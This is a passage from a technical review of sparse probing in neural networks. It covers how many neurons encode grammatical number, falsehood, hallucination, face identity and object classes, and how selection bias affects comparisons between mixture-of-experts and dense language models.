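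The number of neurons involved also changed during training, while the behaviour stayed much the same. The model was already 99% accurate at step 2,000 of 143,000, and ended at 95%. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons at the subject needed to account for at least half of the effect. The count fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but was back up to 41 at step 50,000. Ten smaller models tended to need fewer neurons as training went on, apart from two whose training had been unstable.

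Grammatical features may be encoded in unusually few neurons. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that explain its predictions, without choosing the behaviours in advance. They found nine neurons that select "is" or "are" after "there", and another nine that detect the plural ending "-s". Without the second group, the model continued "some NGOs" with "leaders" instead of "are", as if "NGO" were singular. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Grammatical groups made up 2.9% of those the team classified but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts covered.

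*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a coarser test. Removing the 0.5% of units most closely tied to syntax lowered scores on a grammar benchmark by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. With 5% of units removed, the drops were 15.2% and 12.7%, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units were removed.

### The number a reader needs and the number the model uses

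The smallest sufficient set of neurons can be smaller than the set the model uses. For example, Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of the six "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with almost all the other neurons in the same layers removed. They measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones (0 means no change). The distance was 4.56 with none of the six, 0.68 with one particular neuron, 0.07 with that neuron and one partner, and 0.06 with all six. A search for the smallest sufficient set would stop at two neurons, even though all six contribute.

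A probe may also be able to read a category from more units than the model itself uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the 70-million-parameter Pythia model using the learned features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. More features marked plural nouns than changed the verb when altered, and a probe could use any of the marking features to detect a plural. Removing the plural features that affected the verb made the model choose singular verbs, while removing the corresponding singular features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. The neurons that Yao and colleagues found at the subject fit this account, since they respond strongly to plural nouns but about as weakly to singular nouns as to words that aren't nouns.

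## Falsehood and faces, where information is spread over many units

Probes for some grammatical categories seemed to need hundreds of units. A probe for false statements in Pythia kept improving until it had about a thousand neurons, which several different ways of encoding falsehood could explain. In a face-recognition network, by contrast, a few randomly chosen units are enough to tell people apart, because every unit carries information about identity.

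### The search for a falsehood neuron

Gurnee and colleagues thought Pythia might have a dedicated neuron for falsehood. They trained probes on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with true or false completions, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" followed by "Paris" or "Rome". Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The paper's brief account of the experiment doesn't specify which Pythia model was used, so 1,024 neurons could be anywhere from 6% of a layer, in the largest model, to half of a layer, in the smallest.

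The team thinks the probe picks up a pattern of confusion or dissonance that follows an unexpected completion, rather than falsehood itself. "Rome" is both false and improbable here, and a language model is trained to predict which words are probable. A single surprising word could slightly change the activations of many neurons.

One way to separate truth from plausibility is to train a probe on plausibility alone and then test it on facts. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) does this in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, with probes that distinguish likely from unlikely words in non-factual text. Probes built from a summary of how the MLP layer maps its input transferred better to true and false statements than probes built from activations. The paper concludes that the better-performing probes capture the act of producing a truthful statement. But they were trained without truth labels, so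 they may work only because true statements tend to be more plausible.

Gurnee and colleagues also failed to find individual neurons for prefixes and suffixes, although a dense probe detected these features fairly well. They suggest that a model doesn't need such neurons because each token's vector already contains the information. A late rise in probe accuracy can therefore occur even for a feature that the layer doesn't need to compute.

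### What a probe with a thousand weights can fit

A probe on 1,024 neurons has 1,025 adjustable numbers, including the constant. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of examples such a classifier can fit without a single error. For N examples in general position, which roughly means that no special alignments exist among them, the number is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, k)],

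where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 2^N possible labellings. If N is at most k + 1, the probe can fit all of them, and if N = 2(k + 1), it can fit exactly half.

For large k, the share of labellings that a probe can fit falls abruptly as the number of examples grows. With k = 1,024, a probe can fit more than 99.9% of the labellings of 1,900 examples, but less than 0.1% of the labellings of 2,200. With k = 1, it can fit only 3,800 of the 2^1,900 labellings of the smaller set. A perfect training score on 1,900 statements would therefore be uninformative at k = 1,024, because the probe could almost certainly fit random labels just as well.

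Cover's result doesn't explain the 90% by itself, since Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes on held-out examples, where a probe trained on random labels would be right half the time. But as with parts of speech, a large probe may memorise individual words. Memorising "French" as false, for example, would help if the word is more often a false completion than a true one in both the training and held-out sets.

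A large probe can also add up many weak correlates. In the Gaussian model, 1,024 neurons with independent noise reach 90% accuracy if each has a separation of d = 0.08, while a probe on any one of them would reach 51.6%. These weak signals could reflect truth, surprise, the topic or the rarity of the last word, and the accuracy curve would look the same in each case. Falsehood could also be a composite feature, with different neurons for false claims about geography, sport and so on.

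Dense probes in newer models separate true from false statements well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that does this with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that only capable models have a consistent direction for truth, so the Pythia models may have been too weak. But it also warns that such probes may not measure truth, because probes often pick up features that merely correlate with their target. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) adds that models encode a simple notion of truth, consistency with most of the training data, and that its direction can shift when a sentence contains a negation.

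### Small sets of hallucination neurons

More recent studies do report small sets of neurons, mostly for hallucination, where a model gives a plausible but false answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, and trained a classifier on these measurements with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They call the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

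The chosen neurons make up 0.002% of all neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or roughly nine. A classifier using them was about 70% accurate on new trivia questions, compared with 56% for one using the same number of random neurons. Across the six models, accuracy ranged from 70% to 84% with the chosen neurons and from 56% to 68% with random ones.

This doesn't contradict the Pythia result. A sparse probe that uses nine neurons and reaches 70% accuracy might well count as poor, and Gao and colleagues chose their neurons from all layers at once. The labels also differ, since Gurnee and colleagues asked whether a given statement was false, while Gao and colleagues asked whether the model's own answer was wrong. A question that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten is probably obscure, so the neurons may respond to obscurity. Gao and colleagues, however, think the neurons promote compliance, because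 amplifying them generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, give in to mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions.

On questions about things that don't exist, random neurons in Mistral-7B gave 81% accuracy, compared with 91% for the chosen neurons. Much of the information was therefore available almost anywhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen neurons gave 43% accuracy on these questions, below both the random neurons and the 50% expected from guessing.

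A re-test by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used even fewer neurons. In two 4-billion-parameter models, two to nine of 348,160 neurons gave AUCs from 0.61 to 0.97, depending on the questions. The highest scores, on biomedical questions, may be inflated because the team counted refusals as wrong answers, and a refusal is probably easier to detect than a false claim.

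Cavus and colleagues also checked whether these neurons are special, and mostly they aren't:

- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some neuron that the classifier had left out.
- When the team resampled the trivia data and selected again, two selections of ten neurons typically had about six in common.
- The neurons selected for biomedical questions and for web-search questions did not overlap at all. Yet the classifier trained on web-search questions had an AUC of 0.81 on the biomedical ones.

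The penalty explains much of this. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Many other neurons could have replaced the selected ones. Zeroing the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

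The signal also depends on the subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained such classifiers on six domains in five models. The average AUC was 0.78 when the classifiers were tested on the domain they were trained on, but only 0.56 on a different domain. They conclude that each domain has its own hallucination neurons, which would make hallucination a composite feature. However, their domains include sentiment in financial news and vulnerabilities in code, where a wrong answer is hardly the same as an invented fact. Transfer was better between the three question-answering datasets of Cavus and colleagues, with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

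Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for neurons that favour true answers without using a probe. They estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the correct option over the incorrect one, and kept those that mattered on at least 40% of questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 37 such neurons cut accuracy from 62% to 43%, while zeroing 37 random neurons had no effect. Random guessing would score 50%, so the neurons clearly influence the choice. But all the tests were multiple choice, so the neurons may help the model choose between options in general.

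| Study | Data | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | True and false completions | About 1,024 from one layer | 90% accuracy |
| Gao and colleagues | 2,000 trivia questions per model, always answered correctly or always wrongly | 0.001% to 0.035% of all neurons | 70% to 84% accuracy on trivia |
| Cavus and colleagues | Three sets of 2,000 questions, filtered in a similar way | 2 to 9 of 348,160 | AUC of 0.61 to 0.97 |
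| Vaddi and Vaddi | 1,000 questions in each of six domains | Varies with a penalty tuned for each domain | AUC of 0.78 within a domain, 0.56 across domains |
| Li and colleagues | 790 questions with a true and a false option | 35 to 655 | Zeroing them lowers accuracy by 1 to 19 points |

No study has shown that any of these small sets detects falsehood itself, so the Pythia result still holds within its limited scope.

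### Identity, gender and viewpoint in a face network

In the falsehood experiment, both the choice of neurons and the fitting of weights could affect the curve. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020), a study of face recognition, avoided the first problem in all its curves and the second in its most important one. The researchers tested a network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. The network's last layer before the classifier describes each face with 512 numbers, one per unit. They used about 22,000 test images of 3,531 people, keeping between 2 and 512 units and drawing 50 random sets of each size.

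The identification test compared images in pairs. The AUC is the probability that the network's representations of two images of the same person are more similar than those of two different people. It was about 1.0 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4 and 0.72 with 2.

These values closely match the Gaussian model for equally good units with independent noise. Starting from 0.72 for two units, the model predicts 0.80 for four and 0.95 for 16. It also predicts about 0.66 for a single unit, which the study didn't test.

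Every unit separated identities, and on average identity accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's response. Chance alone would give about 16%, because there were only about six images per person. The figure ranged only from 66% to 76% across units, so choosing units carefully could hardly have helped. The units were only weakly correlated with one another (95% of the correlations were below 0.17 in absolute value), so each seems to add new information about who the person is.

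Gender and viewpoint were much harder to read from a few units. A linear classifier using all 512 units identified gender with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 57% for always answering "male". Accuracy fell gradually as units were removed. Gender accounted for only 0.45% of the variation in an average unit, which corresponds to d = 0.14. If noise were independent across units, 512 such units would reach about 94% accuracy, so weak signals spread over many units are enough to explain the result.

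A linear model predicted viewpoint, the angle of the head, to within about 7 degrees from all the units in the layer, but did no better than chance with 32. Accurate prediction required nearly half of the layer. Even so, 32 units could still contain some information about viewpoint. Viewpoint accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in an average unit, so 32 uncorrelated units might explain 6% of the variation in viewpoint. This would reduce the typical error by only 3%, which would be hard to see on a graph.

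Gender and viewpoint look less scattered along axes other than the individual units. Parde and colleagues rotated the space to its principal components, which are ordered by how much of the variation they explain. Identity was mainly in the first 150 components, gender between about 150 and 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. They argue that the units need not line up with these directions, because any rotation of the space would identify people equally well.

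### Chosen units against random units

A probe can decode identity from a few units in the face network, even though all the units carry information about it. A fast rise in accuracy as units are added therefore doesn't show that a feature is localised (that particular units carry most of the information about it). To show localisation, a researcher has to compare accuracy from the best k units with accuracy from k units drawn at random (the random-subset control).

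Suppose one unit in a layer of 512 is dedicated to a feature, with d = 4, and the others carry no information. A search finds that unit immediately, but a random set of 16 units includes it only 3% of the time. If all units are equally good, searching for the best ones has no advantage over picking at random. The table gives the Gaussian model's predicted accuracies for independent noise, with separations of 0.58 and 0.14 to match the estimates for identity and gender.

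| k | One dedicated unit, best k | One dedicated unit, random k | All units with d = 0.58, any k | All units with d = 0.14, any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 61% | 53% |
| 16 | 98% | 51% | 88% | 61% |
| 128 | 98% | 62% | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 512 | 98% | 98% | over 99.9% | 94% |

With 16 units, the identity code is almost as accurate as the dedicated unit, and the difference between the two codes is clear only when units are drawn at random. The same comparison separated part-of-speech tags from the more widely spread CCG supertags in BERT, and it would also help with falsehood. If 1,024 random neurons in Pythia came close to 90% accuracy, there would be little reason to think the chosen ones had a special role.

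A large gap between chosen and random neurons doesn't mean the chosen ones are unique. If a layer of 16,384 neurons had 50 copies of a dedicated neuron, the best single neuron would score 98%, but a random set of 16 would include a copy only about 5% of the time and would average 52%. The gap would be almost as large as with a single dedicated neuron. Hallucination neurons may be a less extreme case, since they beat random neurons but have many close substitutes.

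### Object classes in an image network

Researchers were already counting units in image networks in 2014. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) investigated whether such networks contain "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for cells that respond only to one very specific thing, such as a person's grandmother. To qualify, a filter for cats had to fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else.

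They studied the 256 filters in the fifth layer of a network and 20 classes of object. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all the filters, ranked the filters by weight, and retrained on the top k. The score was average precision, which averages the precision of a detector over different levels of recall. They then counted the filters needed for 50% and 90% of the full score. These are some of the counts after the network had received extra training on the same kind of images:

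| Class | Filters for 50% of the full score | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 2 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 30 |
| Dog | 3 | 35 |
| Cow | 10 | 50 |
| Boat | 15 | 80 |
| Bird | 20 | 80 |

Agrawal and colleagues found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, and concluded that most of the code is distributed. Bicycles show why they needed both thresholds, since one filter is enough to reach 50% of the full score but reaching 90% takes 30 filters.

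The result for people is less impressive than it looks, because they make up more than a third of the labelled objects in the dataset. Even a filter that responds at random has an average precision above 0.33, and half of the full score is at most 0.5, which isn't much higher. A single filter that reaches half of the full score for bicycles is much better evidence, because bicycles are rare.

Some of the larger counts may reflect composite features, since boats and birds vary a lot in appearance. The counts also cover only the highest-ranked filters. Without the curve for random sets, we can't tell how much better the best 35 filters are than any other 35.

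### Neuron-dropping curves

Neuroscientists call a plot of decoding accuracy against the number of recorded cells a neuron-dropping curve. For example, *Representation of Attended Versus Remembered Locations in Prefrontal Cortex* measures the probability of correctly estimating a location from a single trial of activity in neuron groups of different sizes. The curves are also common in research on brain-machine interfaces, which convert brain activity into the movements of a cursor or robotic limb. There they help show how much recording more neurons would improve decoding. *How to read neuron-dropping curves?* (Lebedev, 2014) discusses how to interpret them.

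In brains, as in language models, high accuracy at k = 1 can mean either that one neuron is dedicated to the feature or that many neurons carry the same information. In *Molecular layer interneurons in the cerebellum encode for valence in associative learning*, a classifier identified a stimulus with 94% accuracy from all the recorded cells and 83% from a single one. The researchers had drawn the cells at random, and they concluded that the information was highly redundant.

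Accuracy can also rise gradually because a feature is a composite. *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans* predicts a worm's movements and, like the 2014 image study, counts how many of the highest-weighted neurons are needed to reach 90% of the full performance. In at least some recordings, the decoder combined neurons for different parts of the behaviour, such as turns in one direction but not the other, rather than mainly averaging copies of one signal.

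Accuracy can fall as neurons are added. In *Encoding of Spatial Attention by Primate Prefrontal Cortex Neuronal Ensembles*, most curves levelled off by about 20 neurons, but in a few groups a single neuron gave the best accuracy and adding more reduced it. The paper attributes this to noisy, poorly tuned neurons. The plateau can come much later in other parts of the brain. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity* found that accuracy in decoding an animal's position from the hippocampus was still improving noticeably with hundreds of neurons. The slope of the fitted curve fell to 5% of its initial value only at 346 to 1,402 neurons, depending on the animal. Noise shared between neurons accounts for some of the levelling off.

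Random draws of k neurons overlap more as k approaches the total number of neurons, so their results agree more closely than those of independent samples would. Two random halves of a 512-unit layer share about 128 units, and all draws of 512 are identical. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* therefore stops at 120 neurons, with 500 random draws at each size.

As in language models, decoding accuracy can depend heavily on which neurons are chosen. *Ensemble Fractional Sensitivity* reports that decoding improves much more with neurons chosen for their influence on the decoder than with random ones. *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* tests whether the rest of the population holds the same information by removing the 120 most selective neurons, decoding from the others, and comparing the result with 500 runs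 that each remove 120 random neurons. This kind of test would reveal the 50 copies in the earlier example, because accuracy would stay at 98% after the best one was removed. If that neuron were the only one that held the information, removing it would reduce accuracy to chance.

Researchers produce most of these curves from existing recordings, fitting a new decoder to each set of neurons. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* removed neurons from the decoder's input while animals were using their brain activity to move a cursor. Losing three neurons out of 10 or 15 cut accuracy by more than half. The decoder presumably relied on the full set, so even neurons that a refitted decoder could have done without may have been essential during live control.

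## Larger models and mixture-of-experts models, compared by their curves

Researchers also use accuracy curves to compare networks. If one network's curve lies above another's at small k, they often conclude that its neurons are closer to representing single features. That conclusion is only safe if the two curves come from equivalent tests. A network with more layers, neurons or experts gives a researcher more chances to find a good probe, including one that is good by luck.

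### From 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Gurnee and colleagues varied k, the number of neurons a probe uses, from 256 down to 1 in seven Pythia models. These models are well suited to comparing sizes because EleutherAI trained them all for the same number of steps on the same text in the same order. The smallest has 12,288 neurons in six layers and the largest has 524,288 in 32.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score. The drop was clearest for programming languages and facts about people, while the curves for parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed with model size. The smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons for some of the simplest features in a collection that covers things like capital letters and digits.

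The team proposed two causes, which move the curve in opposite directions. The first is based on a hypothesis called the quantization model of scaling, in which models learn features roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss, and larger models learn more of them. Parts of speech and common phrases are useful enough for even a small model to learn, so their curves stay the same as models grow. A person's occupation may get its own neuron only in a larger model, which raises the curve at k = 1.

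The other cause is splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad neuron with several narrower ones. In the team's example, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Suppose these three make up 50%, 30% and 20% of capitalised tokens, and that each neuron fires on every token of its own kind and on nothing else. The small model's probe has an F1 of 1 at k = 1. The larger model's probe has an F1 of 0.67 with one neuron, 0.89 with two and 1 with three. Its curve is lower at small k because its neurons are more specific, whereas a lower curve is usually read as a sign that they are less specific.

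A split feature, such as "athlete", is a union of narrower features, so counting how many of the chosen neurons fire on a typical example would help identify it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing for this more directly by training a probe to predict a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower neurons' activations.

A collection's average can stay flat even when individual features change, because the two causes can cancel out. The team looked at the best neuron for each feature separately and found that, as models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, others split, and many stayed the same or varied without a clear pattern. A higher curve also doesn't mean the model relies more on its best neuron, because switching off a French neuron did far less damage in the largest model than in the smallest.

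### Mixture-of-experts models against dense ones

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer gives a model many more neurons without running them all on every token. Features that the router sends to different experts don't have to share neurons, so there may be less superposition. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tests this in real language models by comparing six MoE models with six dense models, which run every neuron on every token.

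They probed for 58 features: 16 parts of speech, 12 features from documents in LaTeX (a typesetting language common in mathematics), 20 from code, and 10 properties of the token's spelling, such as a leading capital. For each feature they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the feature. In the MoE models, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert under test. They then ranked the expert's neurons by the difference in average activation between the two classes and trained probes on the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. They used three quarters of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. They repeated this for every layer of every model, and for every expert in the MoE layers. The published curves show the score of the best layer and expert for each feature and number of neurons, averaged over features.

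The MoE models often scored close to their best with a single neuron (k = 1). The dense models scored poorly at k = 1 and only partly caught up as k grew, so the gap was widest at k = 1. The gap appeared in all four groups of features. The MoE models' scores also varied less from one feature to another.

The most useful comparison is between OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B, both from the OLMo family. Each has about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of them on any one token. OLMoE's curve was clearly higher, and Herbst and colleagues conclude from this that routing matters more than total size. However, OLMoE also has about three times as many neurons (1,048,576 versus 352,256), so it could have more dedicated neurons even if routing made no difference.

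The gap also widened as routing became sparser. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two of its eight experts per token, scored higher than the dense models but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128. The number of neurons can't explain the difference between them, because Mixtral has slightly more per layer (114,688 against 98,304). Herbst and colleagues infer that neurons become steadily more monosemantic as routing gets sparser, but don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

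Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, found the same pattern for a different kind of feature. Their 20 features describe what a user has asked for, such as a formal style or an explanation for experts. They compared three MoE models with dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. Probes scored higher on the MoE models from k = 64 down to k = 1, and the gap was wider between models of the same family. Scores were lower for every model because the labels apply to whole responses, while the probes read single tokens, many of which carry no sign of the user's request.

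### What the router does before the probe starts

Routing can change the proportion of tokens with a feature before an expert's neurons are probed. Suppose an expert receives 30% of the tokens with a feature and 5% of those without it. From a balanced set of 5,000 tokens, 750 with the feature and 125 without it reach the expert. A probe that always predicts the feature is present then has an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.67 on the original tokens. Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the classes after routing, so part of a high F1 at k = 1 may be due to routing.

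If the expert also has a neuron that fires on all 750 positives and on 10% of the 125 negatives, that neuron's F1 is 0.99 on the routed tokens. Over all 5,000 tokens, with its activation counted as zero wherever the router skipped the expert, its F1 is 0.46, because 70% of the positives never reached it. Both scores are valid, but the first covers only the tokens on which the neuron runs, while the second measures how well it tracks the feature across all of the model's input. A dense model's score always covers all of the input, so the published curves compare different measures.

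The paper's appendices contain no control for this filter, but they give some idea of its strength. Herbst and colleagues measured how far the mix of tokens reaching an expert differs from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). One OLMoE expert that promotes closing brackets in LaTeX scored between 0.01 and 0.07, depending on how finely they grouped the tokens. Another, which handles fragments of Asian and African names, scored 0.11 to 0.19, among the highest in the model. The filter therefore seems fairly weak for most experts. However, the search picks the best expert for each feature, and that expert is likely to be one the filter helps.

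*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) suggests where the filter helps most. A router computes its scores as weighted sums of the residual stream, so Ye and colleagues could split the stream exactly into a part that affects the choice of expert and a part that can't affect it. In six MoE models, information about the language, the token itself and its position was mostly in the second part, especially in the middle layers. It affected routing mainly in the first and last layers. The filter should therefore matter little for spelling-based features in the middle of the model. It may matter more for features that depend on a token's role. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the colon took visibly different routes through the experts in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day.

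The personalization study by Islam and colleagues avoids the problem with F1 by using balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. A probe that always predicts "positive" scores 50% whatever the mix of classes, so the MoE advantage in this study can't come from the changed balance of classes. But the study still counted only routed tokens, and the negatives that reached an expert may have been easier or harder to classify than average.

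### The best of many uninformative neurons

Choosing the best of many candidates raises the score even when none of them carries any information. This can happen both when the search selects a neuron within an expert and when it selects among experts.

Take an expert with M neurons, none of which responds to the feature. With n training examples per class, the difference between a neuron's two class averages is pure chance, with a standard deviation of √(2/n) in units of the neuron's own noise. The best of the M neurons will therefore appear to have a separation of about

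z × √(2/n),

where z is the typical size of the largest of M random draws from a standard bell curve, ignoring sign. For M = 1,024, the width of an OLMoE expert, z is about 3.4. An average OLMoE expert receives one token in eight, which leaves about 234 training tokens per class. The best neuron then seems to have a separation of 0.31, which corresponds to an accuracy of 56%. With only 20 tokens per class, the separation would seem to be 1.1 and the accuracy 70%. The number of neurons matters much less than the number of tokens, since z is still only 4.0 for the 11,008 neurons in a layer of OLMo-7B.

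This apparent accuracy disappears on held-out data. The neuron scored best because of chance patterns in the training tokens, and the test tokens have different ones, so its expected test accuracy is 50% no matter how many neurons it outscored.

Choosing the layer and expert by their test scores brings part of the illusion back. The test accuracy of an uninformative probe varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 50%/√T, where T is the number of test tokens. If the search reports the best of C such probes, the typical result is

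50% + z × 50%/√T,

where z is now the typical largest of C draws, counting only upward deviations. It is 2.0 for 32 probes, 3.2 for 1,024 and 3.7 for 6,144. Herbst and colleagues describe no separate validation set, so their curves appear to report the best test scores. The table applies the formula to the dense OLMo-7B and to the four of their MoE models in which the router chooses every expert. It assumes that tokens are spread evenly over experts, that the two classes stay balanced and that the probes make independent errors.

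| Model | Experts used per token | Layer and expert combinations | Test tokens for each | Best accuracy from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 1,250 | 53% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 313 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 768 | 156 | 62% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 156 | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 78 | 71% |

Chance alone would therefore put the MoE models above the dense model, and the models with sparser routing above Mixtral. Sparser routing increases the effect of chance in two ways, because it usually comes with more experts to choose from and always leaves fewer test tokens for each expert.

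These percentages apply to features that no neuron encodes, and the reported scores are far too high for luck alone to explain. But luck can still add several points to a good score. If 20 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B each have a neuron with a true accuracy of 90%, the best of them will typically score about 96% on 78 test tokens. If five layers of OLMo-7B each have such a neuron, the best will score about 91%. This boost should matter most at k = 1, because scores at larger k are closer to 100% and have less room to rise.

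All three of the table's assumptions could be wrong by a lot. Experts in different layers process the same tokens and may make similar mistakes, which reduces the number of independent attempts. On the other hand, routers don't spread tokens evenly. An expert with only ten test tokens has about one chance in 1,000 of classifying them all correctly by guessing, and the paper doesn't mention a minimum number of tokens. Routing can also unbalance the classes, and a probe can then beat 50% by favouring the more common one. The appendices have no control for this selection effect either. The closest thing is a count of how many experts score within 95% of the best one, which doesn't show how much of the best one's lead was due to chance.

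Islam and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of many components favours MoE models, particularly at k = 1. They say they mitigate this by selecting on test data and reporting test scores, but doing so causes the bias. Their larger samples do more to reduce it. With about 50,000 tokens per class, an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 1,560 test tokens, and the best of 6,144 uninformative probes would reach only about 55% accuracy if the tokens were independent. The tokens come from about 100 responses per class, so they aren't independent, and the true figure is probably higher.

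The Pythia sweep has a mild version of the same problem, because the largest model has 32 layers to choose from and the smallest has six. With 1,250 test examples, the extra choice would raise the accuracy of an uninformative neuron by about one percentage point. The larger difference is that the biggest model has eight times as many neurons in each layer, and some of the extra neurons may really be better.

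That advantage is real, but it is weak evidence about the typical neuron. At k = 1, each model's score in the MoE comparison depends on at most 58 neurons, one for each feature, and OLMoE has over a million. A model could have an excellent neuron for each feature even if nearly all its other neurons were polysemantic.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The dense and MoE models in both studies differ in more than their routing. Islam and colleagues note that theirs had different training data and training recipes, so they can't fully separate the effect of the architecture. A fairer test would take the approach of the Pythia models and train a matched pair from scratch, with the same data and the same number of neurons. Much of the uncertainty could be removed more cheaply, with the existing models:

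- Choose the layer and expert on a validation set, then score the winner once on separate test tokens.
- Use the same number of test tokens, with the same balance of classes, for every layer and expert.
- Cut each dense layer into blocks the size of an expert, so that both kinds of model offer a similar number of candidates.
- Score the dense model on the tokens that reached the winning expert, and score the expert on all tokens as well.
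- Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. Whatever score it reaches is the product of selection and class balance.

The last of these would be the easiest and would replace the rough figures in the table with measured ones. Until someone runs such controls, it seems reasonable to believe that MoE models have better single neurons for many features, but not to trust the size of the gap. The trend towards sparser routing is the least certain result, because selection alone would produce a similar trend.

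### Does routing reduce superposition?

There is some independent evidence that it can. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) extended the small models of Elhage and colleagues, which compress many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. Every model had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model had all 20 dimensions in one block, while the MoE models divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

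The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and models with more experts stored fewer. The MoE models tended to stay near one feature per dimension, the most that can fit without overlap. The team's explanation is that a feature interferes only with others in the same expert, so there is less to gain from packing features tightly. With less superposition, the MoE models recovered the features less accurately than the dense model at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as experts were added.

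These results don't quite support the reading of the accuracy curves. Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition, whether or not the features line up with neurons. In their models, the compressed layer has no nonlinearity, so nothing encourages features to line up with its axes. A single-neuron probe could therefore do badly on an expert with no superposition. The comparison also kept the share of active experts between a fifth and a quarter, so it shows the benefit of having more and smaller experts rather than of using a smaller share of them. In other experiments, the team kept one expert active and increased the total to two or three. Superposition generally fell in those experiments too, but the models also had more total capacity.

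Whole experts in real models don't appear to be dedicated to single topics. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) grouped sparse autoencoder features by meaning into about 50 clusters. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and counted how many clusters those features fell into. An expert with one topic would have all 20 in one cluster, and a random assortment would fall into about 17. The average was 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated features can share an expert with little interference because they seldom occur together, which is also the usual explanation for why features share neurons. Ye and colleagues likewise found that single experts were polysemantic, but that the sequence of experts a token passes through was much more specific. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, "overseas"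 and its Chinese equivalents followed the same path.

Herbst and colleagues conclude instead that experts specialize in narrow tasks. They had a language model label each expert from the snippets in which its output was largest, and most labels predicted new examples well. But the new examples also came from text where the expert's output was largest, so the labels could miss whatever else the expert does.

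These findings don't refute the claim about neurons, because an expert with a thousand neurons could handle 11 unrelated topics and still have a dedicated neuron for each. But they do mean that many unrelated features remain inside an expert after routing, and a neuron could respond to several of them without any of the 58 probes detecting it. Recording the winning neurons on ordinary text, as Gurnee and colleagues did for phrases, would show whether this happens. The work closest to such a test is Shabalin and Piotrowski's on Gemma 4, where the best neurons in the routed experts matched their phrase far more often than other neurons did but still failed about four times in five.

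## Sparse autoencoders, where the curve is drawn over learned features

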